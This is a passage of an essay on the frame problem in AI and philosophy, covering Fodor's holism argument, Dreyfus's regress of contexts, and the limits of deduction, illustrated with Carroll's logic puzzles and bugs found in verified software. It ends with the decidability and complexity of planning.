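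A fixed list of relevant facts for each task would not be enough. Gryz (2013) shows this in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* by varying the story. If the battery were on the floor, a robot trying to pick it up could ignore the bomb on the wagon. If the temperature outside the room were –100°C, cold enough to freeze the bomb, the robot could safely pull the wagon out. The temperature would then be relevant, although the robot had good reason to ignore it before.

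### Fodor's argument from holism

Jerry Fodor, who invented the fridgeon, went further and argued that computation, as we now understand it, can't explain how people form beliefs.

Fodor divided the mind into modules and a central processor. Modules handle perception and language, and they are "encapsulated", meaning that each can use only a limited stock of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They go on looking unequal after you have measured them, because your visual system can't use what you have learned. The central processor forms beliefs and can draw on anything the person knows. From this picture, which Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, describe in detail, we can set out Fodor's argument in six steps:

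1. Any fact may bear on any belief. Fodor called this property isotropy, and wrote that "our botany constrains our astronomy".
2. How much support a belief has depends on the whole body of beliefs. Fodor called this property "Quineian", after the philosopher W. V. Quine.
3. Computation is local, in that each step responds only to the form of the symbols it operates on.
4. To judge relevance or overall fit, a computer would therefore have to process the whole body of beliefs, which takes too long.
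5. People make these judgements quickly and fairly well.
6. So these judgements are not computations of any kind we understand.

Astronomy provides an example of step 2. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Astronomers could have revised the law of gravitation, but much else depended on that law, so it was simpler to suppose that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 observers found that planet, Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, but there wasn't one, and a new theory of gravitation explained Mercury's path. We can't tell from the sentence "there is an unseen planet" alone whether adding it makes our beliefs simpler overall, because that depends on what else would have to change.

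Step 1 also makes it hard to know when to stop. If anything might be relevant, a reasoner who has checked a thousand facts can't infer that the next one is irrelevant. Fodor called the problem of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem", and regarded the frame problem as the same problem from an engineer's perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the robot's problem as how it could ever determine that it had revised every belief its action affected. A system that checks its own frame for omissions faces a similar difficulty.

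The weakest part of the argument is step 4. Even if any fact can matter, a reasoner doesn't have to look at every fact, just as a librarian can fetch any of a million books without opening the others. The philosopher Richard Samuels replied to Fodor along these lines. Computation remains feasible if it uses only a little information on each occasion, even if none of the rest is permanently off limits.

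Step 5 is doubtful too. In *So how does the mind work*, Steven Pinker objects that Fodor confused common sense with what the scientific community has accomplished over millennia. Mercury's path, for example, puzzled astronomers for more than fifty years. If everyday reasoning is much less sensitive to the whole body of belief than science is, a computational theory has less to explain.

Dietrich and Fields argue that no physical system could have the two properties Fodor described. The relevance of a fact often becomes clear only afterwards, as when the structure of the solar system turned out to bear on the structure of the atom. So to be certain of considering all the relevant evidence, a reasoner would have to examine every fact in the universe. People also don't have a complete list of their beliefs to check. You believe that it is completely dark inside your liver, but you probably formed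 that belief only when you read this sentence. A reasoner would have to generate all such beliefs before it could tell which ones needed revising.

This refutes a very strong version of Fodor's claim. He required only that the central processor consider a "nonarbitrary sample" of the relevant evidence, and Dietrich and Fields count a sample as arbitrary if it might leave out something relevant. If the sample merely has to be well chosen, their proof doesn't apply, and we still need to know how people choose well. Dietrich and Fields suggest that the mind adds a "promiscuous" search to its more obvious methods. This search compares a new hypothesis with beliefs that resemble it only slightly, for example in spelling or grammatical form, so it might find a connection nobody would have predicted. They offer this as a rough sketch, without evidence that people think this way.

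### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Some AI researchers thought that Fodor had changed the subject. "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas", Patrick Hayes wrote, in a remark that Gryz quotes. The complaint is fair about the technical frame problem, but the relevance problem remains.

McDermott's sleeping dog strategy gives a more substantial reply to part of Fodor's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. Even if its database holds a million facts, the robot updates only two, the cup's location and the cupboard's contents. This explains how a reasoner can keep its beliefs up to date without reviewing them all.

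Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and updates only its record of the cup's location. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot may still have a record that the spoon is in the cupboard. Dennett describes the same mistake with a plate of turkey. If he plans to carry the plate to the table and assumes that nothing else changes, he will wrongly predict that the turkey stays where it was.

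A designer can often prevent such mistakes by choosing better facts to store. If the database records that the spoon is "in the cup", that entry stays true when the cup moves, and the robot can work out the spoon's location when needed. But R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon and still failed, because nothing prompted it to ask where the bomb would end up. The sleeping dog strategy can keep a database accurate, but it doesn't determine which questions to ask. It also requires somebody to decide in advance what the database records and which entries each action changes.

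### Looking things up

R1 could have survived with an index that listed the things on top of each object, if it had checked an object's entry before moving it. The wagon's entry would list the battery and the bomb, so R1 would never have to consider the walls. Such a lookup can take about as long with a million stored facts as with a hundred.

Search engines apply the same idea to billions of pages. For each word, a search engine stores a list of the pages that contain it. If someone searches for "banana" and "mandolin", to use the Encyclopedia's example, it compares the two lists and returns the pages that are on both. If three million pages mention bananas and 200,000 mention mandolins, it doesn't need to look at any others. A process can therefore have access to an enormous amount of information and still be fast, which contradicts step 4 of Fodor's argument if that step is about access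 alone.

But an index only answers queries. The Encyclopedia points out that it remains a mystery how a reasoner could work out that bananas and mandolins, of all things, were relevant to its task. R1's index works because its designer foresaw that things on a wagon move when the wagon does. It wouldn't bring up the temperature on a day when cold could disable the bomb. Someone could link bombs to temperature, but only after realizing that temperature might matter.

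### Competing for a workspace

With an index, one process still has to choose the query. *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005) proposed an architecture in which many processes share this job. According to Baars's global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and they compete for access to a shared workspace. The winning process's message goes out to all the others, some of them respond, and the competition begins again. This produces a single train of thought in which each step draws on the work of many specialised processes.

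R1's plan to pull the wagon would enter the workspace. A process that tracks loads might respond with the message that a battery and a bomb are on the wagon. Once this message had been sent out, a process that handles dangers could respond with the message that the plan would bring the bomb along. Neither process would have to search the robot's whole memory or have any information about the other.

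This explains how information from any domain could influence a decision without a central process sifting all of it. It might also help explain analogies, which Fodor considered the purest case of isotropy because they connect domains that had seemed irrelevant to each other. Shanahan and Baars tentatively concluded that consciousness may go together with the brain's solution to the frame problem.

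Parallel processing reduces the time a search takes but not the total work. A million processors could check a million facts in a thousandth of a second, where a single processor would need 17 minutes. The brain may well have resources on this scale. It is harder to justify the assumptions that each specialist process can detect from a message alone that it has something useful to add, and that the competition between processes favours useful contributions over merely persistent ones. If a process that monitors the colour of the walls keeps winning, the robot will still spend its time on irrelevant facts, as R1D1 did.

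The proposal also answers isotropy better than it does the claim that support for a belief depends on all the others. No specialist has access to the whole body of belief, so none can determine what would make that body simplest. A long series of messages might approximate such a judgement, but the process would no longer be quick.

Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, combines specialists differently. He suggests that sentences of natural language bring together the outputs of several modules, while a creative sentence generator produces new suppositions. The mind then chooses among explanations using principles people already use to interpret conversation and testimony. Carruthers argues that computers could feasibly run such an architecture. Its feasibility depends heavily on the generator, because if most of the suppositions were irrelevant, the mind would have to reject them one at a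 time, as R2D1 did.

### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, thought that rules of relevance could never be enough. A program has to know what kind of situation it is in to know which features matter, but it can't recognise the situation without picking out the right features. Gryz gives the example of a drawing in which two dots are eyes, where one must already have recognised a face to see the dots as eyes. Dreyfus argued that a program that recognises each context by appealing to a broader one faces "a regress of contexts".

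Dreyfus also described a program with a stock description of a birthday party, which makes an exchange of gifts relevant. The program has millions of such descriptions, including one for ordering in a restaurant. To select the right one, it seems to need another description of when to use the first, and so on. In *Why Dreyfus’ Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, Salay distinguishes this regress from the problem of holism, which is that nobody can write a complete set of rules about what is relevant. The regress arises even with a complete set, because the program still has to decide which rule applies now. For example, drivers normally stop at a red light, but not when a police officer is waving cars through after an accident.

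The drawing of a face is really a case of circularity, which a program can handle by judging the features and the context together. Suppose that one drawing in ten shows a face, and that two dots side by side appear in 80% of drawings with faces and in 2% of the rest. If a drawing has two such dots, the probability that it shows a face is:

`(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.82`

The program can detect the dots before identifying them. Once it calculates that a face is probably present, it can classify the dots as eyes. This calculation uses no broader context, but it depends on a fixed ability to detect dots and a fixed set of possibilities to compare.

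The regress is infinite only if every selection requires a further act of reasoning. People act within seconds, so for them it must end. It can end in a disposition, a tendency to respond to certain features without first deciding that they matter. Some dispositions are built in, such as turning toward a loud bang. Others are learned. For example, an experienced driver brakes when a ball rolls into the road, without first working out what kind of street it is. A trained neural network, such as a language model, also responds according to connection strengths set by training, without requiring a further rule to choose which rules to apply.

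Fodor argued that heuristics, or rules of thumb, lead to a similar regress. A reasoner would have to decide which heuristic to use, and before that, how to decide. The same reply works here, because a few features of a situation can trigger a heuristic directly.

Ending the regress in this way can make a creature inflexible. Dennett mentions the *Sphex* wasp, which keeps repeating a routine of checking its burrow until it drops. It doesn't consider which routine to use, even when it should. Dennett found the same weakness in programs built on stock descriptions of situations. They behaved sensibly when events matched the descriptions, but usually couldn't recover gracefully when something unexpected happened. Dreyfus's regress therefore leaves open the question of how dispositions formed in the past can suit new situations, but it doesn't show that a machine can never start to reason.

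### Embodied skill

Dreyfus's own answer was skill. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, he argued that people are usually already busy with something and perceive things as useful or in the way, rather than first perceiving meaningless objects and then working out what they are for. People in a classroom learn to ignore most of what is in the room, but when it gets too warm, "the windows solicit us to open them". He held that such skilled coping involves no problem solving and no internal representations of the world. People do use representations when they solve an equation, but he thought this depended on a background of skill.

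For support, he turned to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded brain activity in animals as they smelled things. Freeman found that the pattern associated with a smell stays the same for only a few days, even if the smell and the experimental conditions don't change. He concluded that the pattern reflects what the smell has come to mean to the animal, not the smell itself. He described the brain in terms of attractors, which are states that a system settles into from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. On Dreyfus's reading, the smell of a carrot puts a rabbit's brain into a state that prepares the rabbit to eat, so the rabbit doesn't have to search through facts about carrots for the relevant ones.

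The philosopher Michael Wheeler also follows Heidegger, but he allows for representations of an "action-oriented" kind. He regards the robots of Rodney Brooks, which respond to their surroundings without a detailed internal model, as a step in the right direction. Dreyfus replied that these robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond only to fixed features of the environment and can't tell when the significance of a feature has changed. To explain how a creature switches between contexts, Wheeler appeals to systems in which each part's contribution depends on those of many others.

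Both proposals leave out an important step. The Encyclopedia objects that Dreyfus doesn't explain how familiarity with the world lets people work out what is relevant in an unfamiliar case. Wheeler describes a system that could change its behaviour as a whole, but the new behaviour could still be wrong. If the change is appropriate, that must be because of how the system learned or evolved.

Salay argues convincingly that Dreyfus was also too quick to reject representations. The regress counts against theories in which a mind first assigns meanings to things and then works out how they apply. It doesn't rule out representations that develop as a body interacts with its surroundings, and some researchers use "representation" for the connection strengths of a neural network in a robot with a particular body. Freeman's findings don't rule out representations either, because a code can change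 every few days and still carry information each day.

Skill is the best explanation when the relevant thing is present and familiar. For example, a porter glances at what is on a wagon before pulling it. Skill explains less about how someone planning a trip suddenly remembers that her passport has expired, since the passport is out of sight in a drawer and can't prompt the thought.

### Good enough

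Defenders of bounded rationality think Fodor and Dreyfus expect too much. The economist Herbert Simon argued that we should judge reasoning by what it achieves with limited time and information. A reasoner that "satisfices", in his term, stops at the first option that is good enough. Writing about the frame problem, McDermott made the related point that people often fail to foresee consequences they could have worked out, as novice chess players do all the time.

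A practical answer to Hamlet's problem is therefore to stop thinking when more thought probably isn't worth the time and effort. A rower can use this rule to decide whether to inspect a boat for leaks, and R1 could use it to stop checking its plan without first proving that nothing else matters.

But R1, like the rower, has to think of a problem before it can decide whether checking for it is worth the effort. If "something dangerous is on the wagon" isn't among the first problems it thinks of, it will stop too early, even though stopping is rational given the problems it has considered. Following Fodor, the Encyclopedia makes the general objection that human limits can justify a boundary on what a reasoner considers but don't determine where to draw it.

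Samuels replied that guarantees don't matter, because people often fail to consider what is relevant. They may fail most often when too many beliefs would need checking. He suggested that the mind uses techniques like those of search engines, which usually find much of the relevant information.

The philosopher Sheldon Chow agrees that such techniques can limit how much a reasoner considers, but points out that this is easy. Considering only the top three items on your shopping list would make any decision fast. We still need to explain why people so often consider the *right* things. Chow says successful programs don't explain this because their programmers had already worked out what was relevant.

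Chow divides the problem. He denies that people ever make sure they have considered everything relevant, except perhaps in science and philosophy, where they try to and make slow progress. So nobody has to explain how they do it. But someone still has to explain how human memory is organised so that a quick search usually turns up something useful. Chow compares this to looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in a large bookcase. If the books are ordered by author, you can go straight to Doyle, but if they are in random order, you can only find it quickly by luck.

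This is a good account of what heuristics can and can't do. It also lets psychologists investigate the problem by studying how memory is organised and when it fails. Chow says little about how memory comes to be organised. He suggests that people keep something like mental files, with links between them that reflect connections in the world. If so, experience sorts most of the information before a task begins, and people will perform worst when a task depends on a connection they have never encountered.

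### Is finding relevance a computation?

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that no algorithm can fully capture how living things find what is relevant. Algorithms work in a "small world", where somebody has defined the problem, but organisms live in a "large world" full of ambiguous cues. Organisms have to turn this large world into a small one before they can solve anything. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization, and attribute it to all organisms, including bacteria.

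Some researchers argue that an algorithm can't find what is relevant without examining everything. To use a heuristic, a reasoner needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a way to tell whether its situation resembles earlier ones, so it must already have picked out some relevant features. If it finds those features by searching, it must first limit that search, which requires another search, and so on without end. They also argue that the features relevant in different situations have no property in common, so nobody can define the complete set in advance.

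Jaeger and colleagues argue that relevance comes from being alive. An organism constantly rebuilds itself and will die if it stops, so some things are good for it and others bad. Its goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it all change one another as it acts. They also argue that computation can't completely capture this kind of organisation, relying partly on a conjecture by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. If the conjecture is true, they write, living things are a counterexample to the thesis that every physical process is computable. They grant that an algorithm can mimic parts of what an organism does.

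Their regress has the same weakness as Dreyfus's, since it can end in a disposition. In their own example, a bacterium swims toward nutrients and away from toxins because of "evolved automatisms" inherited from ancestors that survived. A very short program can express such an automatism: keep going while the concentration of nutrients is rising, and otherwise change direction. Neither the bacterium nor the program has to search for the boundaries of a search. Nutrients matter to the bacterium and not to the program, but this doesn't show that detecting them requires more than computation.

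Finding what is relevant could be a computation even if relevance has no general definition. Turing proved that no program can determine which programs halt, although each of those programs is an algorithm. Similarly, it could be impossible to state in advance everything that organisms will ever find relevant, even if each organism finds it by computation. Jaeger and colleagues compare their argument to Gödel's proof that no sufficiently rich formal system contains all mathematical truths. The comparison is suggestive, but the theorem is about formal systems and implies nothing about how a bacterium works.

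Dietrich and Fields had made a more sweeping objection to non-computational theories in 1995. They cited a result by Fields, according to which the quantum theory of measurement implies that any measurable behaviour of a physical system has a complete computational description. A process without such a description would then not be physical. This conflicts with Rosen's conjecture, at least for measurable behaviour. Jaeger and colleagues could still distinguish simulating a process from being one, since a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. But simulation would be enough for finding relevant facts, because a simulation that always picked out the right fact would have given R1 what it lacked.

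Jaeger and colleagues also claim that algorithms always remain within a frame that a programmer provided, even when they learn without supervision. This is true in the sense that designers choose the sensors and the learning method. But evolution gives a bacterium its frame in much the same sense, and Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that a bacterium can acquire new predictive models only through natural selection. They would answer that an organism's goals arise from keeping itself alive, whereas a machine's come from outside. That difference may be important, but it doesn't explain how a reasoner finds what is relevant. For example, R1's only task was to fend for itself, and that goal did not help it recognize the danger from the bomb.

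## Does deduction escape the problem because it is formal?

Deduction doesn't escape the problem, because a proof only shows what follows from its premises. If a premise is false of the case at hand, the conclusion may be false too, and following the rules of inference doesn't test whether the premises are true. But formal reasoning makes people write their assumptions down, which makes the false ones easier to find.

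The hope that deduction might escape comes from comparing it with induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example of expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because similar-looking bread has nourished people so far. David Hume asked in 1739 what could justify such an expectation. Even if every past observation is correct, the next loaf may be poisonous. A deduction can't fail in this way, since its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. Someone worried that the world might change could therefore hope to be safe by relying only on axioms and proofs.

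### Two conditional guarantees

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, rejects the idea that deduction escapes the problem because it is formal, in a section headed "Formality does not lift the limit". Fauriat takes responsibility for the final version of the paper but discloses that Anthropic's language model Claude wrote the prose. The paper reviews existing ideas and offers no new theorem or experiment, so it is best read as a clear statement of the position, and the case for that position rests on older examples.

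According to Fauriat, induction and deduction both come with a conditional guarantee. Induction works if the observations are reliable and the new case is similar enough to the observed ones, while deduction works if the description it starts from is true. Somebody has to choose the axioms and idealisations for a deduction, just as they have to choose which features to compare in an induction, and the reasoning that follows doesn't test either choice.

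Fauriat retells a story adapted from Bertrand Russell about a turkey. The farmer feeds it every morning, so it grows more confident each day that he will feed it the next, and it is most confident just before he kills it for a holiday. Suppose the turkey had used deduction instead. From "the farmer feeds me every morning" and "tomorrow there will be a morning", it follows that the farmer will feed it tomorrow. The argument is valid, but the first premise is false, and the farmer still kills the turkey. Switching to deduction only moves the risk of error from the inference to the premise.

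The same thing happens in statistics. To work out whether coffee causes heart disease, an analyst can draw a diagram of which variables affect which, then use theorems to determine what the data imply about the effect of coffee. But if smokers drink more coffee and the diagram leaves out smoking, the estimated effect of coffee will include some of the harm that smoking does. The theorems are correct for the diagram, but they can't show that a variable is missing from it.

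Fauriat goes too far in claiming that the limit applies equally to deduction and induction. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false, and the turkey has only two to check. When an inductive prediction fails, all the observations behind it may still be true, so checking them may not reveal a mistake.

Omissions also do less harm in a deduction. Because first-order logic is monotonic, an unmentioned fact can't falsify a conclusion that follows from true premises. An omission usually causes harm by making a general premise false. For example, "dialling the number of someone who is at home leads to a conversation" is false if the phone system can break down. An omission can also leave a true conclusion unproved, as in the first version of McCarthy and Hayes's phone call. A reasoner may also prove something true but overlook what matters more, as when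 Dennett's robot R1 correctly concluded that its battery would come out with the wagon but missed that the bomb would too.

Deduction does establish one thing whether or not its premises are true, which is that *if* they are true, so is the conclusion. Problems arise when people drop the "if", and Fauriat describes how this happens in engineering. Suppose a thermal engineer calculates that a part will stay below 200°C as long as the cooling works. A structural engineer then takes 200°C as a fact and calculates that the part won't bend. Both calculations may be valid, but the final report omits the condition that the cooling works.

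### Tourists and a mad bull

Lewis Carroll, who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, was also a logician. His textbook *Symbolic Logic* (1896) includes an argument about tourists who plan to catch a train but can't get a ride to the station. Anyone in that position who doesn't have enough time to walk there must run. These tourists have plenty of time to walk, so they "need not run".

Carroll suggests trying this on an innocent friend, who will call it perfectly correct, and then asking what would happen if there were a mad bull behind the tourists. With a bull behind them they would have to run, although both premises would still be true, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Carroll offers this as a general test of an argument, and the world of vanishing telephones refuted the phone call proof in the same way. (Carroll calls an argument that fails the test "unsound". Logicians now call it invalid,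 and call an argument sound if it is valid and its premises are true.)

The argument in the bull example was never a valid deduction, as Carroll's formal method shows, so it isn't a case of deduction going wrong because it left something out. The friend assumed that only a shortage of time could make the tourists run, and the premises don't contain that assumption.

We can make the argument valid by writing this assumption into the first premise, which becomes "Nobody who has time to walk to the station needs to run." It then follows that the tourists needn't run, and the bull is no longer a counterexample, because it would make the new premise false. Carroll's method shows that the original argument is invalid and the repaired one is valid, but a tourist who relies on either will walk when he should run from the bull. The method tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises,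 so it doesn't reveal a false assumption once that assumption is a premise.

Carroll's example of a court session shows how easily readers add assumptions. Every prisoner the jury found guilty went to prison, and some of those who went to prison also got hard labour. Most people would conclude that some of the prisoners found guilty got hard labour. But in Carroll's story, only three robbers got hard labour, and they had pleaded guilty, so the jury never gave a verdict on them. The conclusion would follow if every sentenced prisoner had first received a verdict, which readers assume without noticing.

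Carroll also gives a valid argument with false premises: all cats understand French, and some chickens are cats, so some chickens understand French. He concedes that the premises are "not strictly true in our planet" but suggests that they might be true on Mars or Jupiter. The argument is valid on all three planets, so a reasoner has to observe the planet to find out whether the premises are true there.

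### What the Tortoise shows

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue from 1895, raised a different difficulty about deduction. Achilles presents the Tortoise with an argument from geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then adds D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too, and the list keeps growing without the Tortoise ever accepting Z.

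In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction to Carroll's dialogue, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note that nobody published a reply in his lifetime, although a logical paradox he had published the year before drew immediate responses. Philosophers of logic now regard the dialogue as a classic.

The dialogue shows that premises alone never produce a conclusion. A reasoner also needs at least one rule that it simply applies, such as writing down Q when given P and "if P then Q". If we turn the rule into another premise, we need a further rule to use that premise. A proof-checking program avoids this regress because its programmers built the rule in as a procedure. Dispositions can end Dreyfus's regress of contexts in much the same way.

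The rule is reliable because Q can't be false while P and "if P then Q" are both true. This explanation is itself a piece of reasoning, so it wouldn't persuade the Tortoise, but the Tortoise gives no reason to doubt that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise's refusal therefore doesn't support the stronger conclusion some readers draw, that nobody can justify a logical inference at all.

The Tortoise's list and the list of conditions for crossing a river in a boat are both endless, but they grow for different reasons. Each new condition for the crossing may be false. If the boat leaks, for example, the rower won't get across. C and D, however, are true whatever the world is like, and Z follows without them. The dialogue therefore doesn't show that any description of the world is incomplete. It is relevant to the frame problem only as a warning that added premises can't replace a rule.

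### Bugs in verified software

Software provides a practical test of these arguments, because engineers can prove that a program meets its specification and then look for bugs in it. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three systems designed to run across networked computers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

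Fonseca and colleagues traced the bugs to violated assumptions. Eleven were in unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. In one system, for example, the guarantee of consistent data across computers could fail if the network delivered the same packet twice. Three bugs were in the specifications, and the other two were in the verification tools, which could report success without a completed proof. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves.

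The study covered three research prototypes, so we can't infer from it how often verified software fails. It does show that violated assumptions are not always hard to find. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing the places where verified and unverified parts meet, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically, but someone still had to work out that those places needed testing.

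An earlier study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), gives a better idea of what proof achieves. Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. They found more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong instructions for some valid program. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, the wrong translations came from parts that the proof didn't cover. They then tested a later version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong translations. Errors in the parts that make code faster were common in the other compilers, but they found none in the verified parts of CompCert.

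### What a checked proof certifies

Formality also helps before anyone has proved anything. One of the hard problems at the end of Carroll's *Symbolic Logic* concerns five friends who may each take salt, mustard, both or neither with their beef. Carroll gives ten rules, such as that if Lang takes mustard, then either Cole or Mill takes neither, and asks whether they are compatible. If we read them as ordinary "if" sentences, they obviously are, since all five friends can take nothing and then no rule applies. But Carroll adds a note that every rule also works in reverse, so that if Cole or Mill takes neither, Lang must take mustard. Only one of the 1,024 possible arrangements then satisfies all the rules. In it, Barry takes both, Lang takes mustard, Mill takes salt, and Cole and Dix take nothing. People might not notice in conversation that "if" has two readings, but anyone solving the problem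 formally has to choose one.

Formal rules also expose conflicts, such as the one between the frame axiom for moved blocks and the exception for the pot of paint. People who follow informal rules may not notice such a conflict for years. Finding it matters because contradictory premises imply every sentence, so a proof that relies on them establishes nothing.

In mathematics, formal checking also makes long proofs easier to trust. The Feit–Thompson theorem states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is "solvable", meaning roughly that it can be broken down into simpler groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The original 1963 proof is about 250 pages long. In 2012, Georges Gonthier and colleagues completed a version with the proof checker Coq, which they describe in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (2013). Anyone who doubts the theorem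 can now read the definitions and the final statement, and rely on the program to check the proof itself.

The checking program certifies that this formal statement follows from the stated axioms, provided the program and the computer work properly, but not that the statement means what its readers think. In the proof checker Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. Lean will therefore accept a correct proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers, although this is false for ordinary subtraction.

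Even the word "all" can mislead. In Carroll's logic, "all the members are millionaires" implies that there are some members, while in modern logic the sentence is true even if the club has no members. Carroll held that a writer may adopt either rule as long as it is consistent and fits the accepted facts of logic. But under the modern rule, an engineer who defines "valid input" so strictly that no input qualifies can prove that any program handles all valid inputs correctly.

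Pure mathematics largely avoids the problem of premises that don't fit the world. A group is, by definition, anything that satisfies a few axioms, so nobody can object that the axioms leave out some important fact about groups. Fauriat accepts the mathematician's defence that a formal object does what it does, but adds that no formal system can decide which formal tool to apply. That choice matters when someone uses mathematics to describe the world. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. On the Earth's surface, a triangle formed by the North Pole and two points a quarter of the way round the equator from each other has three right angles. Euclid's theorem is still true, but a navigator who applied it to this triangle would be wrong by 90 degrees.

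### Fetzer against Hayes

Premises about what will happen usually rest on past observations. James Fetzer argued in 1991 that the frame problem is therefore an instance of the problem of induction. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes both as problems of justifying some inferences about the future as opposed to others. Patrick Hayes disagreed, and the Encyclopedia calls Fetzer's view highly controversial. *Problems, Problems* (Harnad, 1993) reports that the philosopher Jaap van Brakel considered the frame problem a special case of "the problem of complete description", while Hayes and Kenneth Ford regarded many of the problems under discussion as distinct.

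Fetzer is right about why we believe frame axioms. We think that moving a block leaves its colour unchanged because blocks have kept their colours when people moved them before, and Hume's question applies to this belief as much as to the belief that bread will nourish us. Writing the belief as an axiom doesn't answer his question. Fodor's fridgeon example also supports Fetzer's view, because the question of which properties we may expect to persist is much like Goodman's question of which properties support generalisations.

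But either problem can arise without the other. The designer of a computer game can decide that moving a block never changes its colour. Nobody needs evidence for this rule, so it raises no problem of induction, but the designer still needs a concise way to state everything that each action leaves unchanged. Conversely, Reiter's method lets us state concisely that only painting changes a block's colour, but it gives us no reason to believe this. The technical frame problem is therefore not an instance of the problem of induction. Nor is the relevance problem, as Dennett's example of a robot with perfect probabilities showed.

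Harnad diagnosed the problem differently, arguing that the symbols in a formal system are about the world only because people interpret them that way. A program may store many correct sentences about a room and then behave as if its contents ceased to exist when somebody left. In Harnad's view, we were wrong to think that the program ever understood the room. His remedy was to ground the symbols by connecting them to a robot's ability to recognise and handle the things they stand for.

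Grounding could settle what a robot's premises are about, but it wouldn't make them true. Carroll's tourists know what trains and bulls are, but they could still set off at a walk because none of them had looked behind.

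## Is the frame problem undecidable in an open environment?

The published proof that the frame problem is undecidable in an open environment doesn't work, although its practical conclusion is right. In *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems*, Dietrich and Fields (2020) argued that working out what an action changes in such an environment is as hard as the halting problem, so no program can do it reliably. Any program that attempts this can indeed fail, but because it lacks information, whereas a problem can be undecidable even when a program has all the information there is.

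### Domains that someone can list in full

If a domain has finitely many objects with finitely many properties, a program can use an action's rules after each action to check whether each property changed. Dietrich and Fields accept that the only difficulty in such domains is doing this efficiently.

Planning is harder, but still decidable. A household robot with 400 fluents, each true or false, has 2^400 possible states, a number with 121 digits. In principle, a program could start from the present state, follow every action to the state it leads to, and continue until it reached the goal or ran out of new states. Helmert (2009), in *AI Planning*, notes that planning time is polynomial in the number of states. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the robot's description.

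Even carrying out the plan can take too long. Suppose thirty lamps are in a row, all off. You may switch on a lamp only if all the lamps before it are on, and doing so switches those lamps off. Turning on all thirty amounts to counting in binary, so the shortest plan has 1,073,741,823 steps.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that planning with STRIPS-style actions and a finite list of facts is PSPACE-complete. A program can therefore determine whether a plan exists using memory polynomial in the length of the description, and the problem is as hard as any other that can be solved within such a memory limit. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so the robot's shortest plan has fewer than 2^400 steps. To save memory, the program tries each state as a possible halfway point and tests the two halves the same way, one after the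 other, reusing the same memory. After 400 halvings, only single steps remain. The program stores only a few states for each halving, well under a megabyte in total, but it could run for longer than the age of the universe.

Simpler actions don't necessarily make planning easier. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) notes that planning is still PSPACE-complete if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. For one precondition and one effect, the exact difficulty was unknown in February 2026. For problems of this kind with six facts, a computer needed about two weeks to establish that no shortest plan has more than 39 actions.

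### Infinitely many objects

Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian proved in *When is Planning Decidable?* that STRIPS-style planning is decidable if and only if the language has finitely many names for objects. A single function such as `next(x)` produces infinitely many names: `next(A)`, `next(next(A))` and so on. With infinitely many names, a program that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find one that works if one exists, but no program can recognise every case in which none exists. This is true even if actions delete nothing and have at most one precondition.

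David Chapman had already proved undecidability in 1987 by describing Turing machines as planning problems. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Chapman gave each square of the tape its own name and used facts to record what was on it. If each action carries out one instruction and the goal is for the machine to halt, a plan exists exactly when the machine halts. A planner that always answered correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Such a proof, called a reduction, gives a mechanical way to turn every question of a kind known to be undecidable into a question of the new kind with the same answer.

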